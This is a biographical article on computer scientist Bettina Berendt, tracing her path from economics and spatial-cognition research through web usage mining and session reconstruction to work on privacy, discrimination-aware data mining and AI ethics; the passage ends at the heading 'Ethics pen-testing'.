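# Bettina Berendt: Career and Research of a Computer Scientist at TU Berlin, the Weizenbaum Institute and KU Leuven

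## Who is Bettina Berendt, and how was she trained?

Bettina Berendt is a computer scientist who studies data about people and the harm that using it can cause. Since 2019 she has been Professor for Internet and Society at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). She is also a director of the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin institute for research on the networked society, and a visiting professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, where she was a professor until 2019. The Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Prof. Dr. Bettina Berendt* lists her current subjects as data science and "critical data science", with a focus on privacy, discrimination, fairness and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She became known for her work in an older field, data mining, which uses computers to find patterns in large collections of data. She analysed the traces people leave when they use websites.

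Between 1988 and 1998, Berendt earned four degrees at four universities, the first two in fields unrelated to computing. The fullest account of these years is a 2015 biography from TU Wien. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's profile *Prof. Dr. Bettina Berendt* (2006) lists the same degrees and dates.

| Years | Degree or post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | M.Phil. in economics | University of Cambridge |
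| 1988–1991 | Post in quantitative methods in economics | Freie Universität Berlin |
| 1989–1993 | Teaching commissions in computer science | Freie Universität Berlin |
| 1991 | Diplom-Kauffrau (business economics) | Freie Universität Berlin |
| 1992 | M.Sc. in computer science and AI | University of Edinburgh |
| 1993 | Post in interactive systems | Freie Universität Berlin |
| 1994/95 | Teaching commission in computer science | University of Hamburg |
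| 1996–1998 | Post in artificial intelligence | University of Hamburg |
| 1998 | PhD in computer science | University of Hamburg |
| 1998 | Post in computational visualistics | University of Magdeburg |
| 1998–2001 | Post at the Institute for Computer Uses in Education | Humboldt University Berlin |
| 2001–2007 | Post in information systems; assistant professor from 2003 | Humboldt University Berlin |
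| 2003 | Habilitation in information systems | Humboldt University Berlin |
| 2007 | Post in knowledge-based systems | Jožef Stefan Institute, Ljubljana |
| 2007–2009 | Teaching commissions in computer science | Universidad Politécnica de Madrid |
| 2007–2019 | Department of Computer Science | KU Leuven |
| Since 2019 | Professor for Internet and Society | TU Berlin |
| Today | Director; visiting professor | Weizenbaum Institute; KU Leuven |

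The habilitation of 2003 is the post-doctoral qualification that traditionally entitles a scholar to a full professorship in Germany.

One date in the table is less certain than it looks. researchportal.be's *Bettina Berendt*, an entry in the Flemish research directory, lists her in the department's informatics section at Leuven from 15 September 2007 until 4 August 2020, a year or so after the move to Berlin, and in its research group for Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence from 1 August 2020 onward. Since she stayed on as a visiting professor, the summer of 2020 probably marks a change in the university's records rather than a change of job. Her present posts are not in doubt. She lists the same three in her author biography at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, and in November 2025 she was one of seven people on the Weizenbaum Institute's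 board of directors.

### Economics, business, then computers

Berendt earned her first two degrees in an unusual order, completing a Cambridge M.Phil. in economics three years before her Diplom. Diplom-Kauffrau was the title for women who completed the standard German university course in business, and most students would finish that course before starting a master's degree abroad.

In between, she worked at Freie Universität Berlin in quantitative methods, the mathematical and statistical side of economics. This work seems to have led her to computer science, because from 1989 she also had teaching commissions there in that subject, about three years before she held a degree in it. She received the degree from Edinburgh in 1992, returned to Berlin for a post in interactive systems, and then moved to Hamburg for her doctorate.

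Her Hamburg PhD is formally in computer science, but she did the work in the university's graduate programme for cognitive science, a field in which psychologists, computer scientists, linguists and philosophers study how minds process information. TU Wien describes the doctorate as strongly interdisciplinary, extending especially into cognitive psychology. The German Research Foundation, Germany's main public research funder, supported it first with a scholarship in the programme and then through a project on spatial cognition.

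Berendt's publications from these years are about space and how minds represent it. The University of Bremen's *Publications of Bettina Berendt sorted by journal and type* lists seven items from 1994 to 1998, none of them about privacy, discrimination or ethics. They include a workshop paper, "The Realator: how to construct reality", and a chapter on navigation in a volume on cognitive robotics. The word "qualitative" appears often in the titles. A qualitative description of space uses relations such as "left of" or "further than" instead of coordinates, and part of its appeal is that people seem to think in such relations too.

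Part of this work concerned how people reason about intervals. If interval A overlaps interval B, and B overlaps C, then A may end before C begins, end exactly where C begins, or overlap C. (The computer scientist James Allen worked out the full system of thirteen such relations in the 1980s.) People tend to settle on one arrangement and neglect the others. In 1996 Berendt proposed to explain these preferences with a model of mental imagery in which the imagined intervals have definite lengths, although the premises don't specify any. A co-written chapter in 1998 compared two computational theories of how people build these mental models.

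### How people judge the length of a route

Berendt's dissertation, *Representation and processing of knowledge about distances in environmental spaces* (1999), is about how people estimate distances they have never measured, such as the distance from their home to the nearest station. Its subtitle refers to "a computational model of inferred route distances". In the psychology of the time, an environmental space was one too big to take in at a glance, such as a neighbourhood or a city, so that people had to get to know it by moving around in it. A distance is "inferred" when a person works it out from other things they remember instead of recalling it directly.

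Berendt received her doctorate from Hamburg in 1998. Infix published her 260-page dissertation, written in English, the following year as volume 197 of a German series of AI dissertations, so library catalogues date it to 1999.

Two fields already had theories of subjective distance, and they seemed to be talking about different things. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities to felt ones, described subjective distance as a power function of the real one:

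*s = k · dᵇ*

Here *d* is the real distance, *s* is the felt distance, and *k* and *b* are constants that the researcher fits to the data. If *b* were 0.8, a route twice as long as another would feel about 1.7 times as long. AI researchers instead worked with "qualitative distances", categories such as near and far. In a 1997 conference paper, Berendt argued that the two approaches are related, since both treat felt distance as a representation that preserves something about real distance. The power function preserves ratios, meaning that equal ratios between real distances produce equal ratios between felt distances, while the categories preserve only order.

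She then argued that neither could be enough. Suppose two routes are both 500 metres long, but one runs along a blank wall and the other passes a church, a bakery and a fountain. Any theory that computes felt distance from real distance alone must give both routes the same estimate, but people estimate them differently. Such a theory also doesn't explain what people hold in memory or how they use it to judge a distance. Berendt instead modelled the process of estimation. In her model, people draw on two mental representations, which together hold distances and other spatial relations, so what lies along a route and how the route is divided can affect the estimate.

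Psychologists had by then found two such effects. One is feature accumulation, in which people usually judge a route to be longer the more landmarks and other features it has. The other is route structuring, in which a route that falls into separate stretches usually seems longer than an undivided one. Nobody had worked out how the two relate, and it isn't obvious how to separate them. For example, a bridge halfway down a street both divides the street and adds a feature to remember, so if people overestimate the street's length, it isn't clear which effect is responsible.

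Berendt took up the question in 1997 with Petra Jansen-Osmann, who was writing a dissertation on distance at the University of Duisburg. They built a cognitive model and ran an experiment. In the model, both effects result from how a person retrieves a route from memory for the task at hand. The experiment used a virtual environment on a desktop computer, and its results favoured the view that a dividing landmark makes a route seem longer simply because it is a landmark. Structuring of this kind would then be a special case of feature accumulation.

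That answer turned out to be half right. The experiment became the basis for a series of five, in which some landmarks only filled the route while others also divided it into sections. People who had learned the route by travelling along it overestimated its length in both cases, but not when the only structure came from groups of similar features. People who had learned a similar environment from a map overestimated the route's length if a landmark divided it or if the features formed visible groups, but landmarks that only filled it made no difference. The 1997 account therefore fits people who learned by travelling. People who learned from a map seem to estimate distance differently, and for them the division itself matters.

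Jansen-Osmann's dissertation, *Kognition von Distanzen* (1998), supports the same view and adds a further condition. Across eight experiments with 180 participants, distance estimates depended on features when people had learned the route incidentally, without trying to learn distances. With a map-like view from above, estimates depended on segmentation. When people had learned the distances on purpose, the results supported neither hypothesis because, she argues, they could retrieve the distance directly instead of inferring it. Berendt's model is explicitly a model of *inferred* distance, so these results suggest that it should apply to people who never tried to learn how far it was, which describes most people on most routes. However, the two sets of experiments come from the same small circle of researchers and do not count as independent confirmation of each other.

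The broader idea has lasted. *Spatial Compression in Memory*, a 2025 study of how repeated walks shorten a familiar route in the mind, still treats the number of memorable features as the influence on judged distance that has solid evidence behind it. The review of experiments it follows found no similarly solid evidence that travel time or effort directly affects judged distance.

### Aspect maps

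The second Hamburg project dealt with paper maps. Berendt worked on it with Christian Freksa, an AI researcher whose group studied spatial reasoning, and with Thomas Barkowsky and Stephanie Kelter. They started from the idea, which Barkowsky, Freksa and colleagues set out in *Aspektkarten*, that every map, however detailed, shows only certain aspects of a region from a certain point of view. They therefore used the term "aspect map".

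They were interested in how a map combines pictorial and symbolic representation. The bends of a line on the map depict the bends of the road, while the colour and width of the same line symbolise a class of road, which the reader needs the legend to identify. The researchers compare this to musical notation, where the height of a note on the staff depicts its pitch and the shape of the note stands for its duration by convention.

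The mixture makes maps powerful but easy to misread. Many maps mark a deciduous wood with scattered small tree symbols. The area the symbols cover shows the shape of the wood, but no symbol marks the position of a particular tree. A reader has to know which spatial features of a map match the world. Public transport diagrams raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because their designers distort the geography to suit the passenger's purpose.

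The group used this to build an AI model of map processing. In *Spatial Representation with Aspect Maps* (1998), Berendt, Barkowsky and colleagues closely examined two of the model's operations, extraction and combination. Extraction takes one aspect map and produces another that keeps only selected objects and aspects. For example, it might reduce a full city map to the railway stations and their order. Combination merges two aspect maps into a third.

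Combining two maps is hard because they may not share a spatial framework. Barkowsky and colleagues point out that even a change of scale is not a simple, reversible operation. When cartographers shrink a map, they fuse several objects into a new one, with no counterpart on the original, and put it in a new place. Berendt and colleagues also gave the combination task to people, and found that their formalism could describe and distinguish the different ways people solved it. This is a modest test, since a formalism may describe many strategies without predicting which one a given person will choose. But they did check the model against human behaviour, as Berendt had with route distances.

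She continued the aspect-map work for a while after Hamburg. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin associates the project with the years 1996 to 2001, during which she moved to Magdeburg and then to the Humboldt University. The university's summary of this research, *Spatial Cognition*, extends the finding that people perceive space in a "distorted" way to three-dimensional virtual worlds and "information spaces". It also reports that the work had led to recommendations for designing virtual spaces and user interfaces. Large websites, which visitors navigate page by page, are information spaces in this sense.

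## What did she work on in Berlin from 1998 to 2007?

In Berlin, Berendt switched from studying how people find their way through towns to studying how they navigate websites. Her first post at the Humboldt University was at the Institute for Computer Uses in Education, which ran SchulWeb, an online directory of German schools. She worked with the site and its users day to day. In 2001 she moved to the university's Institute of Information Systems, in the faculty of economics.

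She completed her habilitation there. TU Wien dates it to 2003, while Humboldt University Berlin's *Former Graduate Students* gives 2002. The Humboldt list also includes three of her co-authors from these years: Myra Spiliopoulou, Sarah Spiekermann and Maximilian Teltzrow.

Berendt already had a contact at the Jožef Stefan Institute when she went there in 2007, before leaving for Leuven. Dunja Mladenić of the institute had written *A Roadmap for Web Mining* with her, Hotho and three others.

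### From a server log to a navigation pattern

Web usage mining applies data mining to the records websites keep of their visitors' requests. Berendt tried it on a real site, SchulWeb. *Analysis of navigation behaviour in web sites integrating multiple information systems* (Berendt and Spiliopoulou, 2000) examines whether the structure of a site matches what its visitors expect. Site owners usually tested this with questionnaires, which reach only some users and give few hints about what to change, whereas the server's log covers all users.

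The log they used records the time of each request, the address of the visitor's computer, the page, the browser and the referrer, which is the page whose link the visitor followed. The two researchers took the log from one Wednesday in April, outside the school holidays. They deleted requests for images, which browsers send automatically, and requests from robots, programs that collect pages without a human reader. They identified robots by signs such as requesting pages faster than anyone could read them. This left 32,689 page requests.

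The next problem was that SchulWeb built many of its pages on demand from databases, so almost every search had its own web address and most addresses appeared only a few times. Berendt and Spiliopoulou therefore replaced each address with a description of the kind of search behind it. A visitor could search by federal state, school type, a typed word or any combination of these, which gives seven kinds of list. A search for primary schools in Bavaria and a search for comprehensive schools in Saxony both became "list by state and school type", because the researchers wanted to know how people searched, not which schools they were looking for.

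They then split the requests from each address into sessions of at most 30 minutes. A session is the sequence of pages one visitor requests during one visit.

They could look for navigation patterns only after that, using Spiliopoulou's program WUM (Web Utilization Miner). Ordinary sequence mining counts how often one page follows another at any distance. If many visitors to page A later open page D, the count doesn't show whether they clicked the link from A to D or went through B and C first. A designer needs to know, because a detour suggests that the link is hard to find. With WUM, the analyst specifies a template, such as "page *x*, later page *y*, then page *z* after two to four other pages". The program finds the sessions that fit and merges them into a tree that shows the number of sessions on every branch.

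The analyst can also ask how many visitors who reached one page in a pattern went on to a later one:

*confidence of z relative to x = (sessions matching x … y … z) ÷ (sessions containing x)*

In the paper's example, 100 sessions contain page *a*, 80 of these go on to *b*, and 40 of those reach *e* after two to four further pages, so the confidence of *e* is 40% relative to *a* and 50% relative to *b*.

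On SchulWeb, 1,907 sequences included the German home page. Within eleven steps of it, 16% reached SchulWeb's description of a school and 25% reached a school's own website. Visitors liked lists of all the schools in one federal state best, perhaps because the home page had a clickable map. Those who opened a state list straight from the home page were more likely than average to arrive at a school, but often took a long time. Of 579 sequences with a state list, only 31 went directly from the list to a school's description, while 152 went to another page of the same list, which suggests that the lists were too long.

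Very few visitors typed a search term, but those who did found schools more often and in fewer steps. Berendt and Spiliopoulou suggested relabelling the search option "Name" as "School name" and making cities clickable on the map. They noted that people who type a school's name may already know which school they want, in which case their success would be little evidence that the search box itself helped. They describe all their interpretations as hypotheses about causes, based on observation, that interviews and experiments would have to test.

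### Why sessions have to be guessed

A log lists requests without grouping them into sessions. The address on a request belongs to a computer or a shared connection, so two pupils in the same school may look like one visitor. A cookie, a small file that a site stores in the browser to recognise it later, solves much of this problem. But not every site used cookies and not every visitor accepted them, so analysts needed rules for guessing which requests belonged to the same session.

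In this invented log, all six requests come from the same address and browser version. The last two columns show which session each request belongs to under each of two rules.

| | Time | Page | Referrer | 30-minute limit | Referrer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Home page | none | Session 1 | Session 1 |
| 2 | 10:03 | List of schools | Home page | Session 1 | Session 1 |
| 3 | 10:05 | A school | List of schools | Session 1 | Session 1 |
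| 4 | 10:12 | Home page | none | Session 1 | Session 2 |
| 5 | 10:14 | List of magazines | Home page | Session 1 | Session 2 |
| 6 | 10:38 | A magazine | List of magazines | Session 2 | Session 2 |

The 30-minute limit applies to the whole session, so it starts a second session at request 6, which came 38 minutes after the start. The referrer rule, in its simplest form, starts a new session when a visitor arrives without following a link from a page already in the session, which happens here at request 4. If two pupils shared the connection, the referrer rule may well be right. If one pupil looked up a school, returned to the home page with a bookmark and then spent 24 minutes reading the list of magazines, there was only one session and both rules are wrong. A time rule that allows 30 minutes on each page would get that case right.

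These mistakes carry over into the results. An analyst who trusts the 30-minute limit will wrongly conclude that somebody began a visit by opening a magazine, and might redesign the site for such visitors.

In 2003 Spiliopoulou, Bamshad Mobasher, Berendt and Miki Nakagawa compared rules for reconstructing visits from a website's log in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Session Reconstruction Heuristics in Web-Usage Analysis*. They separated the task of dividing requests among users from that of dividing each user's requests into visits, and proposed measures that reflect errors in both. They tested the rules on a university website's log, both for a particular application and with measures suited to different applications. No rule was best overall, because each rule's performance depended on the site's structure and traffic and on what the analyst wanted to know.

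The measures compare the sessions a rule constructs with the real ones, which are known if the site gives each visit an identifier. Berendt, Mobasher and Spiliopoulou (2002), in *Web Usage Mining for E-Business Applications*, a conference tutorial, explain several. The basic one is the share of real sessions that a rule reconstructs completely, meaning that all the requests of a real session end up together in one constructed session with no foreign request between them. Stricter versions also require the constructed session to start on the right page, to end on the right page, or both. Other measures give partial credit. For a real session *r* and a constructed session *c*:

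*overlap = |c ∩ r| ÷ |r|*  and  *similarity = |c ∩ r| ÷ |c ∪ r|*

Suppose that two pupils made the invented log, the first sending requests 1 to 3 and the second requests 4 to 6. The 30-minute limit puts requests 1 to 5 into one session. That session contains all three of the first pupil's requests, so the overlap is 3/3 = 1, but it also contains two of the second pupil's, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. The rule has completely reconstructed one of the two real sessions, so it scores 50% on the basic measure. A measure that counts partly reconstructed sessions may be enough for a recommendation system, which only uses information about which pages go together. An analyst redesigning a site needs one of the stricter versions, because the first and last pages of a visit matter.

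The tutorial also gives figures from a companion study of two versions of a university site, one with frames (174,660 requests) and one without (115,434 requests). Frames, an old technique, divided the browser window into separately loaded panels. They produced many requests without a referrer, so the referrer rule tended to do worse on the version that had them. On the version without frames, the rule was particularly good at recovering short sessions, and most real sessions were short. The time limits were more robust overall. The researchers thought it might be worth combining the referrer rule with a limit on the time per page.

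These were easy conditions, as they point out. On the version without frames, 92% of the combinations of address and browser belonged to a single user, and different users with the same combination were active at the same time in only 1% of sessions. The rules would presumably do worse on a site whose visitors mostly share connections. The same figures also raise a privacy concern, because a visitor who refused cookies on a site like the one studied would still have been fairly easy to follow for the length of a visit.

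### Semantic web mining

In the SchulWeb analysis, the computer could find search strategies only because Berendt and Spiliopoulou had worked out by hand what each kind of page was for. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had proposed a Semantic Web, in which pages carry machine-readable descriptions of what they mean. One expected benefit was that analysts would have less of this work to do.

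Berendt, Hotho and Stumme (2002), in *Towards Semantic Web Mining*, proposed combining the Semantic Web with web mining. Andreas Hotho and Gerd Stumme were computer scientists at the University of Karlsruhe who worked on ontologies. An ontology is a formal account of the concepts in a field, their hierarchy and the relations between them, often with logical rules added. The three returned to the subject in a much longer 2006 survey, Stumme, Hotho and Berendt's *Semantic Web Mining*, which includes an example of what ontologies are for. Somebody searches a company's internal network for experts on web mining. No page lists any, but the network has records of who attended which course and what each course covered. Given the rule that people who attended a course on a topic know something about it, a program can work out the answer, which a keyword search would almost certainly miss.

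The web is far too big for people to write all this down by hand, but mining can help. Programs can search existing texts, dictionaries and databases for concepts and relations that belong in an ontology, and they can find facts in ordinary pages to fill it. Other programs help to merge ontologies that different people have written for the same field. All the methods that Berendt and her co-authors discuss for this purpose are semi-automatic, so a human expert still checks and completes the result.

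The 2002 paper justifies keeping a human involved on the grounds that a computer would "never be able to fully consider background knowledge, experience, or social conventions". If it could, the paper adds, the Semantic Web would be superfluous, since programs could work directly with conventional pages. Language models now do this, drawing on a great deal of background knowledge, so the "never" looks much too strong today and the remark about superfluity looks rather perceptive.

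The descriptions can also help the mining. A shop's log may contain too few purchases of any one jacket to reveal a pattern. If the products are labelled as jackets or shoes, a program may find that people who buy jackets tend to buy shoes, and it can apply this to a new jacket that nobody has bought yet. Links between pages are another case. Google's PageRank algorithm rated a page by the links pointing to it, whatever the page was about. Berendt and colleagues describe methods that also consider the text around a link to judge whether the page suits the query. They also return to SchulWeb, where they report that the analysis had by then helped to improve the site's search options and had identified patterns that indicate whether a visitor is likely to complete a search or give up.

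Stumme and colleagues point out that the name "semantic web mining" has two readings. "Semantic (Web Mining)" is web mining that uses meaning, and "(Semantic Web) Mining" is mining of the Semantic Web, once there is enough of it to mine. They also say that most of the research they cover fits the name but was not developed to join the two fields. The name was therefore partly a label for work people were already doing. The two overviews make a good case that each field needed the other, but an overview can't measure how much either gained.

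At Humboldt, Berendt led a project on the subject with money from two European Union projects, KDNet and PASCAL. Humboldt University Berlin's *Semantic Web Mining, Ontologies and Knowledge Discovery* describes one aim as using and inferring "metadata on behaviour", or machine-readable descriptions of what people do.

### What shoppers said and what they told a sales bot

Privacy first appeared in Berendt's work on web usage as a practical obstacle. In the SchulWeb paper, Berendt and Spiliopoulou note that cookies would make it possible to identify visitors but are "undesirable due to privacy concerns", and they look for other methods. A year later, Berendt made privacy the main subject of a paper with Sarah Spiekermann and Jens Grossklags, *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (2001), which reports an experiment on whether people protect their personal data as carefully as they say they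 do.

Surveys at the time regularly found that internet users worried about privacy. The experiment compared what 171 participants said with what they did. They first filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to privacy. Then they shopped for a camera or a winter jacket in an online store, where an animated sales bot asked them questions before recommending products. Some questions were plainly useful for choosing a product, while others were personal and had little to do with it. The researchers also varied the store's privacy statement to see whether promising better protection changed how much people disclosed.

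Most participants had said that privacy was important to them, but most of them then answered the majority of the bot's questions, including highly personal ones. The wording of the privacy statement did not affect how much they disclosed.

In 2005, Berendt described the experiment again in *Privacy in E-Commerce*, written with Oliver Günther and Spiekermann. Some participants worried mainly about details that identify them, such as a name or an address, and others mainly about profiles of their interests and habits. Some worried a great deal about both, and some worried very little. The gap between what participants said and what they did was not limited to one kind of concern.

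The experiment measured attitude and behaviour in the same people, which neither a survey nor a server log can do alone. It is therefore good evidence that a questionnaire about privacy is a poor guide to what people will tell a friendly shop. Later researchers called this kind of gap between attitude and behaviour the "privacy paradox".

The experiment is much weaker evidence that people don't care about privacy. Someone may care about it in general and still think an answer is worth giving in return for better advice. Others may not notice how much they have disclosed, because each question seems harmless, or may feel it would be rude to refuse. The participants also knew they were in a university study, and may have trusted the university more than they would a shop. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If people make a considered trade, there may be little to fix, but if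 a chatty bot leads them to answer without much thought, a law that relies on each person to protect their own data won't protect them very well. Berendt and her co-authors leaned towards the second view. They doubted that European data protection law, or technical standards that let a browser compare a site's privacy policy with the user's preferences, would work as intended if users didn't act on their own concerns.

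One response is to put some of the burden on whoever analyses the data. In 2004 Berendt, Teltzrow and Sören Preibusch, who would work with her again at Leuven, presented a web metrics tool for online retailers. It calculated measures of a site's success from customer data while taking into account privacy restrictions on the use of that data.

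## How did her work turn toward privacy, discrimination and ethics at KU Leuven?

Berendt joined KU Leuven's computer science department in September 2007. The Weizenbaum Institute lists her as a professor there until 2019, in the research group for Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence. She kept building data-mining tools throughout, but privacy became central to her work around 2010, discrimination followed in 2011 and 2012, and from 2015 she wrote about the ethics of AI research.

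### Following the news

Her early Leuven work included STORIES, a system she developed with Ilija Subašić to trace how a news story develops over weeks or months, which a search engine's list of articles doesn't show. STORIES divides the articles by period, finds pairs of words that occur together unusually often in one period compared with the whole collection, and draws each period's pairs as a network. In coverage of a missing person, "police" might connect to "search" in the first week and to "suspect" in the fourth. Readers can use these connections to find the articles behind them.

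She continued this line of work. Her 2016 publications on researchportal.be include an article on text mining for news and blogs, and a study with Gunes Acar of purchase details leaked to PayPal. Her news analysis also took on a social purpose. From February 2017 to January 2021 she took part in Diversity and Information Media, a project with several partners, including AI researchers. researchportal.be lists two tools from these years. One is a Diversity Checker (2018), with Jeroen Peperkamp, a step towards recommendations for more diverse journalism. The other is a "digital nudge" (2019), with Quentin Meeus, against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

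### Privacy as more than secrecy

Computer scientists who worked on privacy mostly tried to keep data secret by encrypting messages, removing names or concealing who communicates with whom. In 2010 Seda Gürses and Berendt criticised this approach, which they called "privacy as confidentiality". They considered such tools indispensable but argued that the approach leaves out much of what users need in a society where others constantly collect data about them.

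Berendt applied the argument to her own field in a 2012 article, *More than Modelling and Hiding*. She argued that data miners' methods for finding patterns without exposing individual records could not solve the privacy problem alone, because privacy also involves controlling one's data and negotiating with other people about it. She also wanted researchers to consider the whole data mining process, from collecting the data to acting on the results.

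A lender might analyse anonymous records and find that people who moved house twice in a year often repay late. It could then refuse a new applicant because she has moved twice, which harms her even though nobody has exposed her data or anyone else's. This is a problem of discrimination as much as of privacy, and Berendt later cited her 2012 article for the point that such profiles can continue existing discrimination or create new forms of it.

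Between 2011 and 2014 she worked on SPION, a project on privacy in online social networks, and on a parallel project about data mining for privacy in these networks. Both projects also supported her largest study of discrimination from these years, so her work on discrimination had practical as well as theoretical roots in her privacy research.

### Should software hide discrimination or flag it?

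Discrimination-aware data mining detects or avoids patterns that disadvantage legally protected groups. Three computer scientists at the University of Pisa, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, introduced the problem of finding discrimination in records of past human decisions. A simple measure for this compares two refusal rates:

*ratio = refusal rate in the protected group ÷ refusal rate among all comparable applicants*

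Suppose 1,000 people with similar jobs and savings apply to a bank for similar loans, and the bank refuses 200 of them (20%). Of these applicants, 100 are foreign workers, and the bank refuses 60 of them (60%). The ratio of the foreign workers' refusal rate to the overall rate is 60 ÷ 20 = 3.

A ratio of 3 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. In *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining*, Berendt and Preibusch (2014) point out that discrimination is a property of decisions, and that an imbalance may have other causes. A low ratio doesn't rule out discrimination either if the analyst has looked at the wrong group. Legally, a bank that ignores nationality may still discriminate indirectly through a closely correlated attribute, while a shelter for abused women may turn men away.

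Berendt and Sören Preibusch, her co-author on the 2004 web metrics tool, who was by then at Microsoft Research, distinguished two kinds of discrimination-aware tool. The usual kind removes discriminatory patterns, so the user never sees them. They proposed adding an "exploratory" kind that shows and flags the patterns, because a tool can only hide what its designers already know about. Their example is discrimination against mothers at work. Being a parent is a poor indicator of gender, so a tool that searches for gender and its stand-ins may miss the pattern until somebody notices it and adds "mother" as a category.

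Berendt and Preibusch tested flagging first, in *Exploring Discrimination* (2012). Twenty people played social workers advising clients on loan applications. In nine scenarios, they looked at screenshots from DCUBE-GUI, a flagging tool that Berendt and Bo Gao had presented in 2011, and chose the best recommendation. The participants readily recognised the risk factors and turned them into correct advice, but the study was small and did not compare DCUBE-GUI with another tool.

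The 2014 study made the comparison with 215 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. About half played bank clerks deciding on loans. The others played employees of an anti-discrimination agency and judged whether the bank was likely to grant each loan. The researchers told everyone to avoid discrimination by gender, age, nationality or marital status. Each participant used one of three versions of a fictitious data-mining tool: an ordinary version, one that hid discriminatory rules and one that marked them in red.

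Each of the six scored tasks showed four rules with different certainties. Participants averaged the certainties of the rules for and against the loan, then compared the two averages. For example, certainties of 0.9 and 0.6 in favour, against 0.7 and 0.5, give averages of 0.75 and 0.60, so the answer is yes. But if the 0.9 rule depends on the applicant's age and the 0.5 rule on her nationality, the participant must ignore both. That leaves 0.6 against 0.7, so the answer is no. The researchers designed the tasks so that using the forbidden rules always reversed the answer.

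Participants also rated twelve possible reasons for each decision as favourable, unfavourable or irrelevant. The difference between hiding and flagging appeared in these ratings.

| Measure | Bank clerks | Anti-discrimination agency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Hiding and flagging both better than the ordinary tool | Hiding and flagging both better than the ordinary tool |
| Correct use of legitimate reasons | Hiding best, then flagging, then the ordinary tool | Hiding and flagging about equal, both better than the ordinary tool |
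| Correct reading of all reasons in the rules, including forbidden ones | Hiding best, then flagging, then the ordinary tool | Flagging better than the ordinary tool, and probably better than hiding |

Berendt and Preibusch conclude that hiding suits people who make decisions and flagging suits people who monitor them. The result for monitors is the less certain of the two, because its p-value of 0.02 misses the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01. The comparison for clerks has a different weakness. All four rules in the hiding version were legitimate, so its users only had to do the sums, while users of the flagging version first had to discard two rules. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the permitted rules, whether or not the loan was a good idea.

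Hiding also left some prejudice in place. Between 3% and 14% of the bank clerks with the hiding tool gave at least one forbidden reason, even though none of the rules they saw contained one. Others in the study seem to have thought it was enough to discriminate a little less. One participant reported lowering a rule's weight "a little bit" because the rule used the fact that the applicant was female.

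Removing discriminatory rules from a data-mining system is not enough if the people using it still decide on forbidden grounds. In 2017, Berendt and Preibusch's *Toward accountable discrimination-aware data mining* argued for keeping humans in the loop and scrutinising how they decide. Its design strategies combine algorithms with attention to human behaviour and the user interface. They are based on the accountability principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies.

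### The ethics of doing the research

In 2015 Berendt turned to the conduct of researchers. She wrote "Is it Research or is it Spying?" with Marco Büchler and Geoffrey Rockwell, who both worked in the digital humanities, the study of texts and culture by computer. Edward Snowden had revealed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies two years earlier. A method that finds patterns in novels may also find them in private messages, and the three argued that people who develop such methods should confront this in their research and teaching.

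In 2018 she and Martin Degeling published a critique of predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. They checked products already in use for common data-mining faults and for problems that arise when police rely on such software.

The same year, she helped start FairUMAP, a workshop series on fairness in systems that profile their users and adapt to them. The organisers of the 2019 workshop included Bamshad Mobasher, her co-author on the 2003 session reconstruction study. Both had helped develop ways to track visitors through a website, and they were now asking when such profiling is unfair. The series had reached its fifth workshop by 2022, according to the *BibTeX records* of dblp, a computer science bibliography. Berendt also sat on the steering committee of FAT*, a larger conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

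### Four questions for "AI for good"

By 2018 many AI researchers were running projects "for social good", and several ethics codes called for AI that benefits everyone. Berendt (2018) asks what such promises mean in *AI for the Common Good?!*. The article grew out of a talk she gave in Tokyo in March 2017 and appeared in the journal *Paladyn* in 2019. She names the debates in the social network and media diversity projects as an important source.

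She found the codes vague on important points. According to the Asilomar Principles, a well-known set of guidelines, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", but they include no rule for deciding how many that is or what to do when people's interests conflict. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether the common good is a list of valuable things or whatever a fair procedure produces. Berendt doubts that a list is enough, since twentieth-century dictators also claimed to serve the common good. She proposes four questions for designers and illustrates them with drug policy.

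*What is the problem?* "The drug problem" may mean that people use drugs, sell them, commit crimes to pay for them or die of them. An engineer needs a precise starting state and goal, which usually means choosing one version and forgetting the others. Researchers in Scotland treated deaths as the problem. Their data showed how often people recently released from prison died of overdoses, so they handed out emergency kits with an antidote, and deaths fell. If they had treated drug use as the problem, the same data might have led to a campaign telling people to avoid drugs.

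*Who defines the problem?* Police officers, drug users and Colombians living under the cartels' power would define it differently, and some of them have little chance of being heard. Imprisoned drug users, for example, are unlikely to take part in a software project, even one about them.

*What is the role of knowledge?* More knowledge is not always better, though data scientists tend to assume it is. Addicts generally already know that drugs are bad for them, and new information can burden people who lack the means to act on it. Berendt recommends gathering only the knowledge a task requires.

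Predictive policing is her clearest example for the question *What are important side effects and dynamics?* Software that learns from past arrests may send police back to the same districts, where they make more arrests, which the software then treats as a reason to send them again. Because the data record arrests and not drug use, this cycle can amplify a bias even when people in other districts use just as many drugs.

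Many computer scientists would say they already ask these questions. To check, Berendt examined 99 contributions to four recent meetings on AI or data science for good: 24 from the Data Science for Social Good Conference, 4 from the SoGood workshop, 15 from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 56 from the AI for Good Global Summit.

The vast majority pursued one social goal through one computational goal and discussed no alternatives. Most took their definition of the problem from a partner organisation, which usually also supplied the data. Only one described an explicit process in which several stakeholder groups helped formulate the technical problem. Eleven connected their results to a specific intervention, such as an app for detecting health problems. Just one considered how its findings and the actions based on them might affect each other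 over time.

These figures describe what people reported, which may be less than what they did. More than half of the sample came from the summit, where most contributions were slides with little detail about methods. Berendt used a simple, exploratory method and planned a codebook and more coders for later work. She also notes that "social good" is a more modest aim than the common good, so a project for poultry farmers may reasonably consider only the farmers. Even with considerable under-reporting, counts as low as one in 99 would not support the sceptics' claim that everybody already asks these questions.

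### Ethics pen-testing

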